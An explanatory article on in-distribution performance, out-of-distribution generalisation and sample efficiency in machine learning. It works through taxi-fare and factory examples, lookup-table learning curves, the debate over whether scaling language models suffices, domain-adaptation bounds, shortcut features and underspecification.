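# In-distribution performance, out-of-distribution generalisation and sample efficiency in machine learning

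## The three measures: familiar cases, unfamiliar cases and data needed

In machine learning, a program works out a rule from examples instead of following one that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from labelled emails, an image classifier from labelled photographs, and a language model from text. Researchers test such a program on cases it did not train on, and its score depends a good deal on where those cases come from. In-distribution (ID) performance is the score on new examples from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is the score on examples from a different source, such as emails from another country or a later year. Sample efficiency is how few training examples the program needs to reach a given score.

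Statistical learning theory mostly deals with the ID case. But *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) notes that OOD generalisation keeps coming up in discussions of general-purpose machines, because a large part of what people call intelligence is coping with tasks in new settings.

### One model, two errors

Suppose a program has to learn taxi fares. The tariff is €3 plus €2 per kilometre, but the program gets only a record of past trips, each a pair (x, y) of distance and fare. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) formally lays out the standard set-up for such problems. A learner is a procedure that takes a training set of n such pairs and returns a predictor f from a fixed family, such as all straight lines. The set-up assumes that the pairs are independent and identically distributed ("i.i.d."), meaning that each is drawn independently from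 the same probability distribution P over inputs and answers.

A loss function L gives the size of a single mistake: euros off for a fare, or 1 for wrong and 0 for right if the task is sorting images. The expected error of f on P is then

R(f, P) = the average of L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from P.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because P is unknown. The usual practice is to put some pairs aside at random before training, often a fifth of them, and to average the loss over this held-out test set. The random split matters, since it makes both parts draws from the same P. The error on the training pairs themselves would be a poor substitute: a learner can bring it to zero by memorising them. (How far the training error can mislead is the business of error bounds, which come later.)

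Let Q be a different distribution over the same sort of pairs. If the training record covers trips of 0 to 10 km, Q might cover trips of 10 to 20 km. R(f, Q) has the same formula as R(f, P), with Q in place of P, but the definition doesn't relate the two values. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes R(f, Q) = R(f, P) + Δ. This equation only defines Δ as the difference between the two values, but it isolates the part that classical theory doesn't cover. Classical theory relates the training error to R(f, P), and it cannot constrain Δ without an assumption about how P and Q are related.

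A developer often does not know which Q the model will be used on, so Zhao's definition of OOD risk takes the worst error over a set of possible settings. Choosing the set requires judgement, because a set that is too wide includes settings with arbitrary answers, where no model can succeed, and one that is too narrow leaves out the change that harms performance.

ID and OOD scores are separate measures, so both are worth reporting. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) warns that a better score on Q may come entirely from better ID performance. With enough training on the same data, a larger network tends to improve on both tests.

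### How Q can differ from P

Distribution shift is any difference between the two sources. The usual classification asks which part of the distribution moved and which part stayed put.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of each answer given the input, P(y | x), stays the same. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier whose training photographs show dogs sitting in front of grass, and which is then given a picture of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background. The correct label for that picture is the same as it would have been during training.

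In label shift, the class frequencies change but each class looks the same as before. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives the example of a cough during a pneumonia epidemic. Suppose 80% of people with pneumonia cough, and 10% of everyone else. If 1% of people have pneumonia, about 7.5% of those who cough have it. If 10% have pneumonia, the figure rises to 47%. The probability of pneumonia given a cough has changed, even though the disease produces the same symptoms. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) makes the general point that a stable P(x | y) does not guarantee a stable P(y | x).

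Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and answer. In card fraud, for example, thieves may change their methods, and a pattern of purchases that used to be innocent can become a sign of theft. A model trained on last year's records then learns the wrong answer for that pattern. According to *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020), the fraud literature discusses concept shift more than any other kind. If shoppers change their habits with the seasons while thieves carry on as before, only the inputs have changed, so this is not concept shift.

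Finally, an input may lie outside the support of P, which is the set of inputs that P can produce, however rarely. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs that receives a picture of a fox. They use the term "semantic shift" for both this case and a changed relation, but it is better to keep the two separate, because the old records about thieves are out of date, while the classifier has no records about foxes.

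### Rare inputs and missing inputs

A change in density inside the support is much milder than a step outside it. If one training trip in a thousand is longer than 8 km, but half the test trips are, the learner has little evidence about long trips, though a bigger sample from P would supply more. Even a bigger sample would contain no trips longer than 10 km, because they are outside the support.

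Zhao gives a short proof that no learner can overcome this using the source data alone. Two worlds can differ in a region that has probability zero under P and positive probability under Q, and agree everywhere else. In the taxi case, one town charges €2 per kilometre throughout, and another charges the same for the first ten kilometres and €4 for each kilometre after that. Their records of short trips are identical, so the learner returns the same predictor in both towns and must be wrong about long trips in at least one. Predicting well outside the support therefore always requires an inductive bias (whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the data) that happens to suit the world.

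*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) turned a related split into two measurable quantities, both based on features of the input that do not determine the answer, such as the background of a photograph. Diversity shift is half the total difference in probability over features that only one of the two data sources can produce. Correlation shift concerns features that both sources produce but that go with different answers in each. Both quantities run from 0 to 1. Coloured MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in red or green, is a pure case of correlation shift because colour goes with the label in training and the link reverses in the test. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and its newer test set ImageNet-V2 look practically alike, yet Ye and colleagues estimated a non-trivial correlation shift between them.

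Separating density from support cleanly requires knowing P completely, and with real data it is rarely known completely. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) therefore enumerated the arithmetic programs with up to six operators and trained models to write a program from examples of its inputs and outputs. With the support held fixed, choosing training programs for variety in both structure and behaviour raised the share solved at the first attempt from about 10% to about 19%. In another experiment, they placed every program on a map by its structure, trained on the central 80% and tested on the rest. Performance fell by more than 30%. However, the outer programs use the same few symbols as the inner ones and are outside the support only on that particular map. The border would be somewhere else if the programs were described differently.

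Geometric extrapolation is different from prediction outside the support of the training distribution, though people often confuse the two. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) defines extrapolation as prediction outside the convex hull of the training examples, which is the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. If the training examples are random points on a circle, their convex hull is a polygon, and every new point on the circle falls outside it despite coming from the same distribution. When inputs have many dimensions, new points usually fall outside the hull, so being outside it does not show that an input is outside the support.

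### How much data a learner needs

A learning curve plots error against the number of training examples. Since one training set may be lucky, Viering and Loog define the curve as an average: C(n) is the mean of R(f, P) over all the training sets of size n that P could yield. The level that the curve approaches as n grows without limit is the learner's asymptotic performance. Its sample efficiency at a target error ε is a matter of the smallest n for which C(n) is at or below ε, and fewer examples means higher efficiency. (Neural network researchers often use "learning curve" for error against training steps. Viering and Loog call that a training curve.)

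A claim about sample efficiency has to state the target, because learning curves can cross. One learner may do better with a hundred examples and worse with a million, so neither is more efficient overall. Error also doesn't always fall as the amount of data increases. Loog and Viering (2022), in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, collect cases where the expected error rises for a stretch and then recovers, and others where it reaches its best value at some finite n and gets worse from there on, even with unlimited data.

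The taxi example shows all three measures. One learner fits a straight line through the recorded trips. The other finds the recorded trip closest in distance and predicts the same fare. Both train on trips spread evenly over 0 to 10 km.

| | Straight line | Nearest trip |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on P (0–10 km) after 1,000 trips | €0.00 | €0.01 |
| Average error on Q (10–20 km) after 1,000 trips | €0.00 | €10.02 |
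| Trips needed for an average error of €0.10 on P | 2 | 100 |
| Asymptotic error on P | €0.00 | €0.00 |

Two trips of different lengths are enough to determine a line. For the other learner, n trips leave gaps of about 10/n km, so the nearest recorded trip is typically 5/n km away, and at €2 per kilometre the error is about €10/n. Beyond 10 km it always predicts the fare of the longest recorded trip, about €23, when the true average is €33. After a thousand examples, a test on short trips would show almost no difference between the two learners. The line does better on Q only because the tariff stays linear beyond 10 km. In the town that charges €4 per kilometre after the tenth, the line would also be wrong by €10 on average.

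The ranking of real models can also change between familiar and unfamiliar cases. Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024), in *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, trained five kinds of model to predict the formation energy of crystals. On a random test split of one large database, the random forest, a fairly simple method that averages many decision trees, had the largest error of the five. They then removed every compound containing a given element from the training data and tested the models on those compounds. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the hardest cases, the random forest ranked first or second.

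### How developers train and use a language model

P is less obvious for language models because their training data arrive in stages. *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) lists the usual stages as pretraining on a very large body of text, fine-tuning on curated pairs of prompt and response, and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates the proportions because its makers published every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen skills such as mathematics and code, then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. The next stages are fine-tuning on example responses, then training on pairs of better and worse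 responses, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In RLVR, the model trains on its own attempts at tasks, which must have answers that can be checked automatically. The check compares the model's answer with a known solution or, for code, runs it against tests. In the form that *DéjàQ* (2026) describes, the reward is 1 or 0, and training maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference version of the model.

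In-context learning happens after training, when the model is in use, and changes none of its parameters. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the model as picking up a task from the text of the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs some English words with their French equivalents and ends after "cheese"; the model should continue with "fromage". A handful of examples is enough, but the model has already been trained on trillions of tokens, and counting those makes its sample efficiency less remarkable. Zhao treats the prompt as a tiny dataset from Q. It can point the model to the right local rule, or to a wrong one if the examples are unrepresentative.

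Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, conclude that a single training distribution P is too coarse for foundation models, and they define OOD separately for each training stage. For example, a coding instruction in an odd format may be similar to the pretraining data but unlike anything in the fine-tuning data. If the model then fails, it has failed to follow the instruction, though it may well have the knowledge to carry it out.

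### Out of which distribution?

One objection to this vocabulary is that "outside the training distribution" is incomplete until someone names the larger set of cases, as with the complement of a set in mathematics. The phrase can refer to a reworded question or to a field of knowledge that does not exist yet. It is also unclear whether an unfamiliar board game is out of distribution for someone who has played fifty others, since the rules are new but the dice, turns and pieces are not. The blogger shash42, in *Does "generalization" generalize?*, complains that people mean something different by generalisation each time they argue about it, and proposes treating it as a continuous spectrum of how far one can correctly extrapolate from what one has seen.

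Work on crystals supports this. Li and colleagues built more than 700 tests that their field would count as OOD, each with some chemical element or crystal symmetry missing from training. Most were easy. When a single element was left out, 85% of the tests on one database had over 95% of their variation explained by the best model. The test materials mostly lay in regions that the training data covered well. For materials outside those regions, more training data helped only marginally or made performance worse. The OOD label covers both kinds of test, so it gives little indication of how a model will perform on either.

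For language models, even the boundary of the training distribution's support is of limited use. Almost any string of words might have some tiny probability of appearing on the web, and an input with a probability far below one in n will most likely be absent from a sample of n. Coverage is therefore the more practical concept. It is the degree to which the training data represent the range of situations that arise in use.

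R(f, Q) is a definite number once P and Q are fixed, whatever one calls it, so the objection does not affect the measurement. It applies to the label "OOD" used alone, and to claims such as "these models cannot generalise out of distribution", which two people can dispute while agreeing about every experiment. Naming the training source and the test source every time avoids this problem, as in "trained on trips under 10 km, tested on trips of 10 to 20 km". For a language model, the training source includes the training stage. If the developer has not published the data, the description should include that too. From here on, every OOD score is reported with both names.

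## Why success with unlimited data proves little: the lookup-table argument

In the taxi example, the nearest-trip learner and the straight line both have zero asymptotic error on short trips, although only the line contains a rule for fares. In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Joar Skalse uses a cruder version of the nearest-trip learner to argue against the strong scaling hypothesis, the claim that enlarging present methods, with minor additions, is enough to reach general intelligence. The post dates from when GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, was the usual example of scaling. Skalse deliberately collected arguments on only one side, and does not think any of them strongly refutes the hypothesis.

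### The case for scaling, and a table that satisfies it

Skalse reconstructs the case for scaling from two premises. The first is that next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that a system that solved it could solve every other AI problem too. Many people believe that answering questions at a human level is AI-complete, and a question can be posed as a text whose next words are the answer. The second premise is that language models get steadily better at next-word prediction as their size, training time and data grow, and are approaching a level that is at least human. If both premises hold, enough scaling leads to general intelligence.

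Language models passed people at next-word prediction long ago. Buck, Fabien and Lawrence compared the two on internet text in *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, and Skalse notes that even GPT-1 was ahead. GPT-1 could not answer questions like a person, so human accuracy at next-word prediction is too low a standard.

Skalse offers two assumptions that would repair the argument. The first is that the asymptote is higher, so that a model close to it predicts well enough to do any AI-complete task from a prompt. The second is that a model must develop the internal mechanisms for most intelligent behaviour as it approaches the asymptote, even if somebody then has to extract the useful parts.

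Now take a program that stores every training text in a table. Given a passage that is in the table, it returns the most common continuation, or picks one at random in proportion to how often each occurred. Given any other passage, it assigns every word the same probability. If all texts come from one fixed distribution, then with enough data and storage this program gets as close as anyone likes to the best possible score. (The best possible score still includes some errors, because many passages have more than one reasonable continuation.)

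The table therefore satisfies the second premise, even with the higher asymptote. If the premises were sufficient, a large enough table would be a general intelligence, but clearly nobody could build a general intelligence that way. Decision trees and Gaussian processes, two older methods, would also reach general intelligence eventually. Skalse concludes that the case for scaling also needs the premise that language models reach the required level with a practical amount of data and computation. The post leaves open whether they do.

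The lookup table does not answer the other repair, because a table has no internal machinery to extract. Skalse calls that repair murkier and objects to it separately, arguing that a good score can have unexpected causes. For example, many people used to think that a program would need strategic concepts such as control of the centre to beat the best chess players, but tree search was enough.

### How fast a table learns

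The table may need a very large amount of data, depending on how often each case occurs. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, calculates this amount for a simple version of the table. There are infinitely many numbered cases, each with one correct answer. The learner recalls the answer to any case it has seen before and makes an error on any other.

Let θ_i be the probability of case i. The probability that n training examples all miss case i is (1 − θ_i)^n. The table makes an error on case i only if this has happened and the next case is i, so the expected error is

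C(n) = the sum over all i of θ_i (1 − θ_i)^n.

If there are m equally likely cases, this is (1 − 1/m)^n, or roughly e^(−n/m), which falls exponentially as n grows. Real data are usually more lopsided. In ordinary text, the most common word occurs about twice as often as the second and three times as often as the third, a pattern known as Zipf's law. Hutter therefore takes θ_i proportional to i^−(α+1), where α > 0. A smaller α gives rare cases more of the total probability.

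A rough argument gives the shape of the curve. After n examples, the table has probably seen the cases with a probability above 1/n and missed most of those below. The probability θ_i drops to about 1/n when i is around n^(1/(α+1)). The total probability of all the cases beyond number k is proportional to k^−α. Putting the first result into the second gives an error proportional to

n^−β, with β = α/(1 + α).

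Hutter derives the same exponent from an integral, which also gives the constant factor. Halving the lookup table's error takes 2^(1/β) times as much data.

| α | β | Data needed to halve the error | Data needed to cut the error tenfold | Examples needed for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4 times | 100 times | about 8,000 |
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 8 times | 1,000 times | about 1.4 million |
| 0.1 | 1/11 | 2,048 times | 100 billion times | about 6 × 10^22 |

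The number in the bottom right corner is about ten billion times the number of tokens in Olmo 3's pretraining text. Yet all three rows describe smooth power laws, which appear as straight lines on logarithmic axes. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* warns that such a line can look like steady progress even as returns diminish.

Hutter also tried the calculation on the first 20,469 words of a real book, where more than half of the distinct words occur only once. The lookup table's error fell roughly as a power law over a moderate range, then faster, because a finite text has a finite vocabulary. In another version of the model, the answers are noisy, so the learner has to average over repeated cases. Its error levels off at the noise level, and the gap to that level shrinks by the same power law as before. This version is closer to real text, where one passage can have several continuations.

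### What the curve leaves open

Hutter calls the model totally unrealistic for deep learning, but says it captures a true reason why error falls as it does with more data. The model does not need to be realistic to serve as a counterexample in the argument about scaling. Its learner cannot generalise at all, yet it produces a smooth power law, so such a law does not by itself show that a system generalises.

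*Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Novikov, 2026) derives the formula again and reports that research on debugging, assembly and repair work had arrived at it independently. In that research, the learner masters situations that occur with unequal frequency, just as the table does. Other mechanisms can also produce a power law. One is averaging many learners who each improve exponentially at different speeds. Another is training a single network whose error has many components that shrink at different rates, although that curve is plotted against training steps, not examples. Novikov considers it practically impossible to tell from an observed curve which mechanism produced it.

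Novikov goes further and argues that the shape of the curve mostly reflects the environment and only secondarily the learner. That seems too strong. The two taxi learners trained on the same trips and had very different curves, because one of them generalised. Novikov acknowledges that the model leaves out generalisation and the transfer of skills, so it can't show how much they matter.

The curve also applies to only one source of data. Suppose every question has k possible answers. On inputs outside the support of its training distribution, the table is right one time in k, whether it was built from ten examples or 10^20. Inside the support, its error on a different test source does fall as training data grows, but the speed depends on how often each case appears in training. If case i has probability θ_i in training and q_i in the test source, the expected error after n training examples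 is the sum of q_i (1 − θ_i)^n.

Changing how often each case appears in the test can greatly increase the table's error. Suppose the probabilities are θ_i = 1/i − 1/(i + 1), which fall roughly as i^−2 (α = 1). With 8,000 training examples, the table has an error of 1% on new examples from the same source. The thousand most common cases make up 99.9% of that source, but a test that presents those same cases equally often gives an error of about 85%, because most of them did not appear in the training examples.

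### Why a language model is not a literal table

We can check whether a language model could be working as a lookup table by counting strings. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000^20, or about 10^94, different strings of 20 tokens. Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text contain at most 6 × 10^12 of them.

Most of the 10^94 strings are gibberish, so the comparison exaggerates. But even if only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would be 10^20 plausible strings, and the training text could contain at most one in 17 million of them. That share shrinks quickly as passages get longer. A table keyed to 20-token passages would contain almost none of the passages in a new text, apart from things like famous quotations and standard licences. For the rest, it would give the correct next token a probability of 1 in 50,000.

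Training itself provides evidence that language models do far better than this on fresh text. Hutter points out that GPT-3 most likely trained on each piece of data at most once. The loss recorded during such training is therefore mostly loss on unseen text, and it falls well below the level of uniform guessing, so the model cannot be a literal table of passages.

However, this calculation establishes only that the model has learned something that applies to passages it has never seen. Even a table keyed to only the last two tokens, which has at most 2.5 billion entries, would give a prediction for most new text. More importantly, Skalse does not say that language models are literal tables, and uses "memorisation" in a broader sense. In the comments below the post, Skalse suggests that a model might learn a massive collection of simple heuristics that together produce human-like text, and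 compares this to an extremely large random forest. One commenter replied that intelligence might well consist of such a collection, a disagreement that counting strings can't settle.

### Learning rules instead of inputs

A model could learn how small parts combine into larger ones. Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart study this with artificial data in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025). In a simple case, a label expands into two symbols, each of which expands into two more, and so on for L levels. Every level has v possible symbols, and every symbol can expand in m ways. The learner sees the bottom row of symbols, called tokens, and has to name the label.

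With v = 10 symbols, m = 10 expansions per symbol and L = 4 levels, the bottom row has 16 tokens and there are 10^16 possible rows. If all expansions are equally likely, a lookup table needs about 7 × 10^15 examples to have a 50% chance of recognising a newly drawn row. But the whole system has only 400 expansions (4 × 10 × 10), and a deep network can learn them from roughly v·m^L = 100,000 examples.

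The learner needs fewer examples because some pairs of tokens are interchangeable. Two pairs that are expansions of the same hidden symbol occur equally often with any given label. Chance variation hides this in a small sample, but once the sample is large enough, the learner can group pairs with similar label frequencies and treat each group as one symbol. It then faces the same problem with half as many tokens and one fewer level. Each example provides evidence about an enormous number of other inputs, because the same few expansions occur in all of them.

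Cagnetta and colleagues then made some expansions at one level rarer than others, following Zipf's law with an exponent a that corresponds to α. The error of their image-style networks stayed high until the number of examples was well above v·m^(L−1), then fell as a power law with exponent a/(1 + a), the same as the lookup table's. But storing whole inputs cannot explain this, because the probability of any particular input shrinks exponentially with its length.

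The match arises because a learner can't deduce a rare expansion from the common ones, so it needs enough examples of each. In this respect the learner resembles a table whose entries are rules. The slope is therefore the same whether a learner memorises inputs or learns rules, but the amounts of data needed can differ by many orders of magnitude. This supports Skalse's demand that the argument take the amount of data into account.

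The result was different when the networks had to predict the last token instead of the label, which is closer to what a language model does. Here the frequencies of the expansions affected the details of the curve but not its overall slope. A network first learns how the last token depends on its immediate neighbours, which it can do by memorising short strings. With more data, it can detect weaker correlations over longer distances and use more of the context. In one experiment, with 32 symbols and 8 expansions for each, the theory predicts that every further level takes 64 times as much data and cuts the remaining avoidable loss to a quarter, which is a power law with an exponent of 1/3. The slope stayed the same whether all the expansions were equally common or each symbol had only one.

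So the lookup-table explanation of the power law may be wrong for language models. But natural language is less regular than these data, in which every input has a tree of the same shape.

All these tests measure in-distribution performance, and an input with an expansion that never occurs in the training source would still be outside its support. But the learner needs less coverage, because the training data only have to include each of the 400 expansions often enough and can omit nearly all of the 10^16 inputs.

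### Understanding and memorising

As a first attempt at separating understanding from memorisation, Skalse suggests that a system understands a problem if it gives a roughly right, or at least reasonable, answer for any input. It has memorised the problem if it gives right answers only for inputs in the training distribution. One example is a child who knows that anything times 0 is 0, that anything times 1 stays the same, and that 11 times a single digit is that digit written twice. This child can get a decent mark on some arithmetic tests without knowing how to multiply.

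Another example is a fully connected neural network (one in which each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer) trained to copy binary numbers. If the training data contain only odd numbers, the network does not reliably copy even ones. All odd binary numbers end in 1, so the data fit both "copy the last digit" and "always write 1 at the end". A person would probably guess the first rule. The network can represent that rule, but its inductive bias does not favour it.

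The definition gives odd results in some cases. A network that has learned all 400 expansions correctly labels inputs it has never seen, which a literal table cannot do. But if the network fails on an input with an unfamiliar expansion, the definition puts it in the same class as the table. One commenter objected that memorisation and generalisation form a spectrum, as compression ratios do. That fits the example better, because 400 rules that cover 10^16 inputs are a very compact description, while a table of all the inputs is not compressed at all.

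Another commenter argued that people would fail the test too. GPT-3 could play chess but could not solve a small maze described in words, and Skalse had taken this as evidence that the model relied on memorised cases. The commenter bet that Skalse could play chess but could not fold a protein, even after hearing the rules, and would struggle to navigate a ten-dimensional space. Such failures would not show that people have merely memorised chess, so the commenter saw no reason to accept the same inference about a language model.

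Skalse replied that folding a protein should be possible if the number of states were similar to that in chess, and that ten dimensions would be harder but manageable. GPT-3, by contrast, struggled with mazes of about five states, though it is a 2020 model and this result may not apply to current ones. Skalse added that the brain most likely does not learn by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that trains neural networks, so the two need not share the same weaknesses.

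The commenter is right about the definition as it stands. No learner can give right answers for every input from data alone, as the example of the two towns with identical records of short taxi trips showed. The objection is much weaker against a definition that compares how well two learners do on a named test source after the same training. People could fail at protein folding and still do better than a network in many such comparisons.

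The two also disagreed about whether the training task would force a model to learn general rules. The commenter gave the example of a scrambled text containing "= 32 44 +" and one missing number. The best guesses are 76, 12 and −12, and a model needs to add and subtract to find them. The commenter argued that if text prediction is hard enough, a model can do it very well only by developing general representations. Skalse answered that OOD generalisation and the amount of data needed matter at least as much as the asymptote. A general representation is useful because it extends to new cases, and this benefit disappears if a model acquires the representation only after training on all the cases it was meant to cover.

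## Why the two scores come apart

A score on held-out data comes with a mathematical guarantee, but only for the source that supplied the test examples. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. Applied to a model's accuracy on n test examples from P, it gives

probability that measured and true accuracy differ by more than t ≤ 2e^(−2nt²).

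Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = √(ln 40 / (2n)). With n = 10,000 test examples, t is 0.0136, so the measured accuracy is within about 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy on P, with 95% confidence. This holds for any model and any P. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

The guarantee requires that nobody used the test examples to choose the model. If a developer tries 1,000 models on one test set and keeps the best, the 40 in the formula becomes 40,000 and the margin grows to 2.3 points.

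The same reasoning limits how far training error can be from error on new examples, because training also chooses among rules, in this case all those the model can represent. A network with a million 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^32,000,000 rules. With a million training examples, the margin is 333 percentage points, which is useless because error can't exceed 100%. Sharper bounds exist, but Zhao notes that a bound of this type can be valid and still numerically loose for networks that fit all their training data.

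Q appears nowhere in these formulas. A classifier with 95% accuracy on P could have any accuracy at all on Q.

### A bound on the error elsewhere

To limit the error on Q, one has to measure how Q differs from P. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, did this for tasks with two possible answers. Let H be the family of rules that the learner can choose from. For every rule f in H,

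R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + D + J.

D is a distance between the inputs of the two sources, P and Q. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of inputs from P and some fraction of inputs from Q, and D is the largest difference between these fractions across all pairs of rules. J is the smallest total of error on P and error on Q that a single rule in H can achieve.

To prove the bound, let g be the best joint rule. Wherever f is wrong on Q, either g is wrong too or the two disagree, so R(f, Q) is at most R(g, Q) plus their rate of disagreement on Q. By the definition of D, that rate is at most D higher than their rate on P. On P, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so the rate there is at most R(f, P) + R(g, P). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, because J = R(g, P) + R(g, Q).

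Suppose an alarm warns of machine failures, and H contains every rule of the form "sound the alarm above t degrees". The training data come from a factory where readings are spread evenly over 0 to 100 degrees and machines fail above 75. In a second factory, readings are spread evenly over 50 to 150 degrees. Rules with cut-offs of 0 and 50 degrees disagree on half the readings in the first factory and none in the second, so D is 50 points.

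If machines in the second factory also fail above 75 degrees, a cut-off of 75 is perfect in both factories and J is zero. A learner that has found this cut-off makes no errors in either factory, although the bound on its error in the second is 50%. If the second factory's machines instead fail only above 125 degrees, the best joint cut-off is 125. That cut-off is wrong on a quarter of the readings in the first factory, so J is 25 points. The learner's cut-off of 75 is now wrong on half the readings in the second factory, and the bound is 75%.

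More data from P can reduce R(f, P) to the lowest value that H allows, but it does not shrink D or J, which depend only on P, Q and H. Unlabelled inputs from Q help to estimate D. One practical method is to train a classifier to tell inputs from the two sources apart. The better it succeeds, the larger the distance. This estimate has a margin of error, which in Ben-David's theorem is about 19 points with 10,000 inputs from each source, even for simple cut-off rules. Estimating J is harder still, because it requires labels from Q, which the developer usually lacks.

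In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) proved that without labels from Q, no method is sure to succeed if either D or J may be large, even when the relation between input and label stays fixed. In their simplest example, points on a line belong alternately to P and Q. With 1,000 points from each source, any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of both, so D is only a thousandth. Every P point has the label 0 and every Q point the label 1. A learner that can use only cut-off rules will find that "always 0" is perfect on P, but this rule is wrong on all of Q. J is close to 1 even though D is tiny. The example is artificial, but it shows that covariate shift, which much of the field assumes, guarantees very little by itself.

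### Giving some examples more weight

When only the frequencies of the inputs have changed, a developer can correct for this by reweighting the training examples. Let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of input x under P and Q. Then

R(f, Q) = the average of w(x) · L(f(x), y) over pairs (x, y) drawn from P, where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

The error on an input that is ten times as common in Q as in P is multiplied by ten, so minimising the weighted error on P is the same as minimising the error on Q.

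In the earlier taxi example, one training trip in a thousand is longer than 8 km, but half the test trips are. Each long trip therefore gets a weight of 500 and each short one a weight of about 0.5. Among 10,000 training trips, about ten are long, and they carry half the total weight. The usual formula for effective sample size (the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares) gives 40. The correction is right on average, but the learner gets only about as much information as 40 ordinary trips would provide.

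For a 15 km trip, p(x) is zero, so computing the weight would mean dividing by zero. The training data also contains no trip of that length to weight.

Reweighting can also make results worse inside the support. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues describe pairs of tasks with indistinguishable training data, where reweighting greatly improves the result in one and makes it much worse in the other. The method also assumes that the relation between input and answer is the same in both sources, which nobody can check without labels from Q.

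### A shortcut, worked through

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in other settings. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) mentions pneumonia detectors that may rely on metal tokens in the X-ray image instead of signs of disease. A small calculation shows why a good learner would rely on a shortcut.

A program has to sort pictures into two equally common classes using their shape and colour. Shape indicates the right class 85% of the time in every setting. Colour indicates it 95% of the time in training, but only 5% of the time in the new setting. The two cues' errors are independent.

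If a cue is right with probability r, the strength of its evidence is the log-odds ln(r/(1 − r)), and the log-odds of independent cues add. In training, the log-odds are 1.73 for shape and 2.94 for colour. When the cues agree, the total is 4.68, or 99% confidence. When they point to different classes, colour's log-odds are 1.21 higher, which gives a 77% chance that colour is right. The best way to use both cues on P is therefore to follow colour every time.

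| Colour | Shape | Share of training source | Share of new setting | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 80.75% | 4.25% | right |
| right | wrong | 14.25% | 0.75% | right |
| wrong | right | 4.25% | 80.75% | wrong |
| wrong | wrong | 0.75% | 14.25% | wrong |

The program scores 95% on new pictures from the training source and 5% in the new setting. A program that used only shape would score 85% on both. In the bottom row, which covers 14% of the new cases, both cues point to the wrong answer, and the program gives that answer with 99% confidence.

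More training data doesn't stop a learner from relying on colour instead of shape, and at first it makes this more likely. With ten training pictures, there is about a one in nine chance that shape agrees with the label more often than colour does, so a learner might pick shape by luck. With a thousand pictures, that almost never happens.

The Ben-David bound is nearly exact here. The colour rule and the shape rule disagree on 18.5% of training pictures and 81.5% of new ones, so D is 63 points. The best joint rule is the shape rule, which is wrong on 15% of pictures in each setting, so J is 30 points. Adding D and J to the colour rule's 5% error on P gives a bound of 98% on its error on new pictures, which is actually 95%.

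### Equally good models that differ elsewhere

In the colour example, the training data favoured the shortcut, but training data often don't favour any rule over the others. If colour and shape had matched in every training picture, a model that went by colour and a model that went by shape would have scored the same on P, and something arbitrary would have determined which one training produced.

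D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call this underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained the same image classifier many times and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but their accuracy varied far more on blurred, pixelated or otherwise degraded ones. Copies of a model that detects eye disease from photographs of the retina also differed more on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

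In a model of an epidemic, two pairs of parameter values can fit the same early data but predict different peaks. Early on, infections grow at a daily rate of b − 1/d, where b is the number of people each infected person infects per day and d is the number of days a person stays infectious. The growth rate is 10% a day both when b = 0.3 and d = 5 and when b = 0.15 and d = 20, so both pairs fit the first weeks of case counts equally well. But the standard equations predict that 6% of people will be ill at the peak with the first pair and 30% with the second.

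A larger test set from P would not help a developer choose between such models, because their errors on P are the same. The developer has to test them on the kind of Q that matters, or know something about the task that rules one of them out.

### What a network does where its data end

When nothing else determines a learner's predictions outside the training data, they depend on its inductive bias. For example, many networks consist of ReLU units, which compute max(0, wx + b) for an input x. The graph of one unit is flat on one side of some point and slopes in a straight line on the other. A sum of such graphs consists of straight pieces joined at kinks, and it continues in a straight line beyond the last kink.

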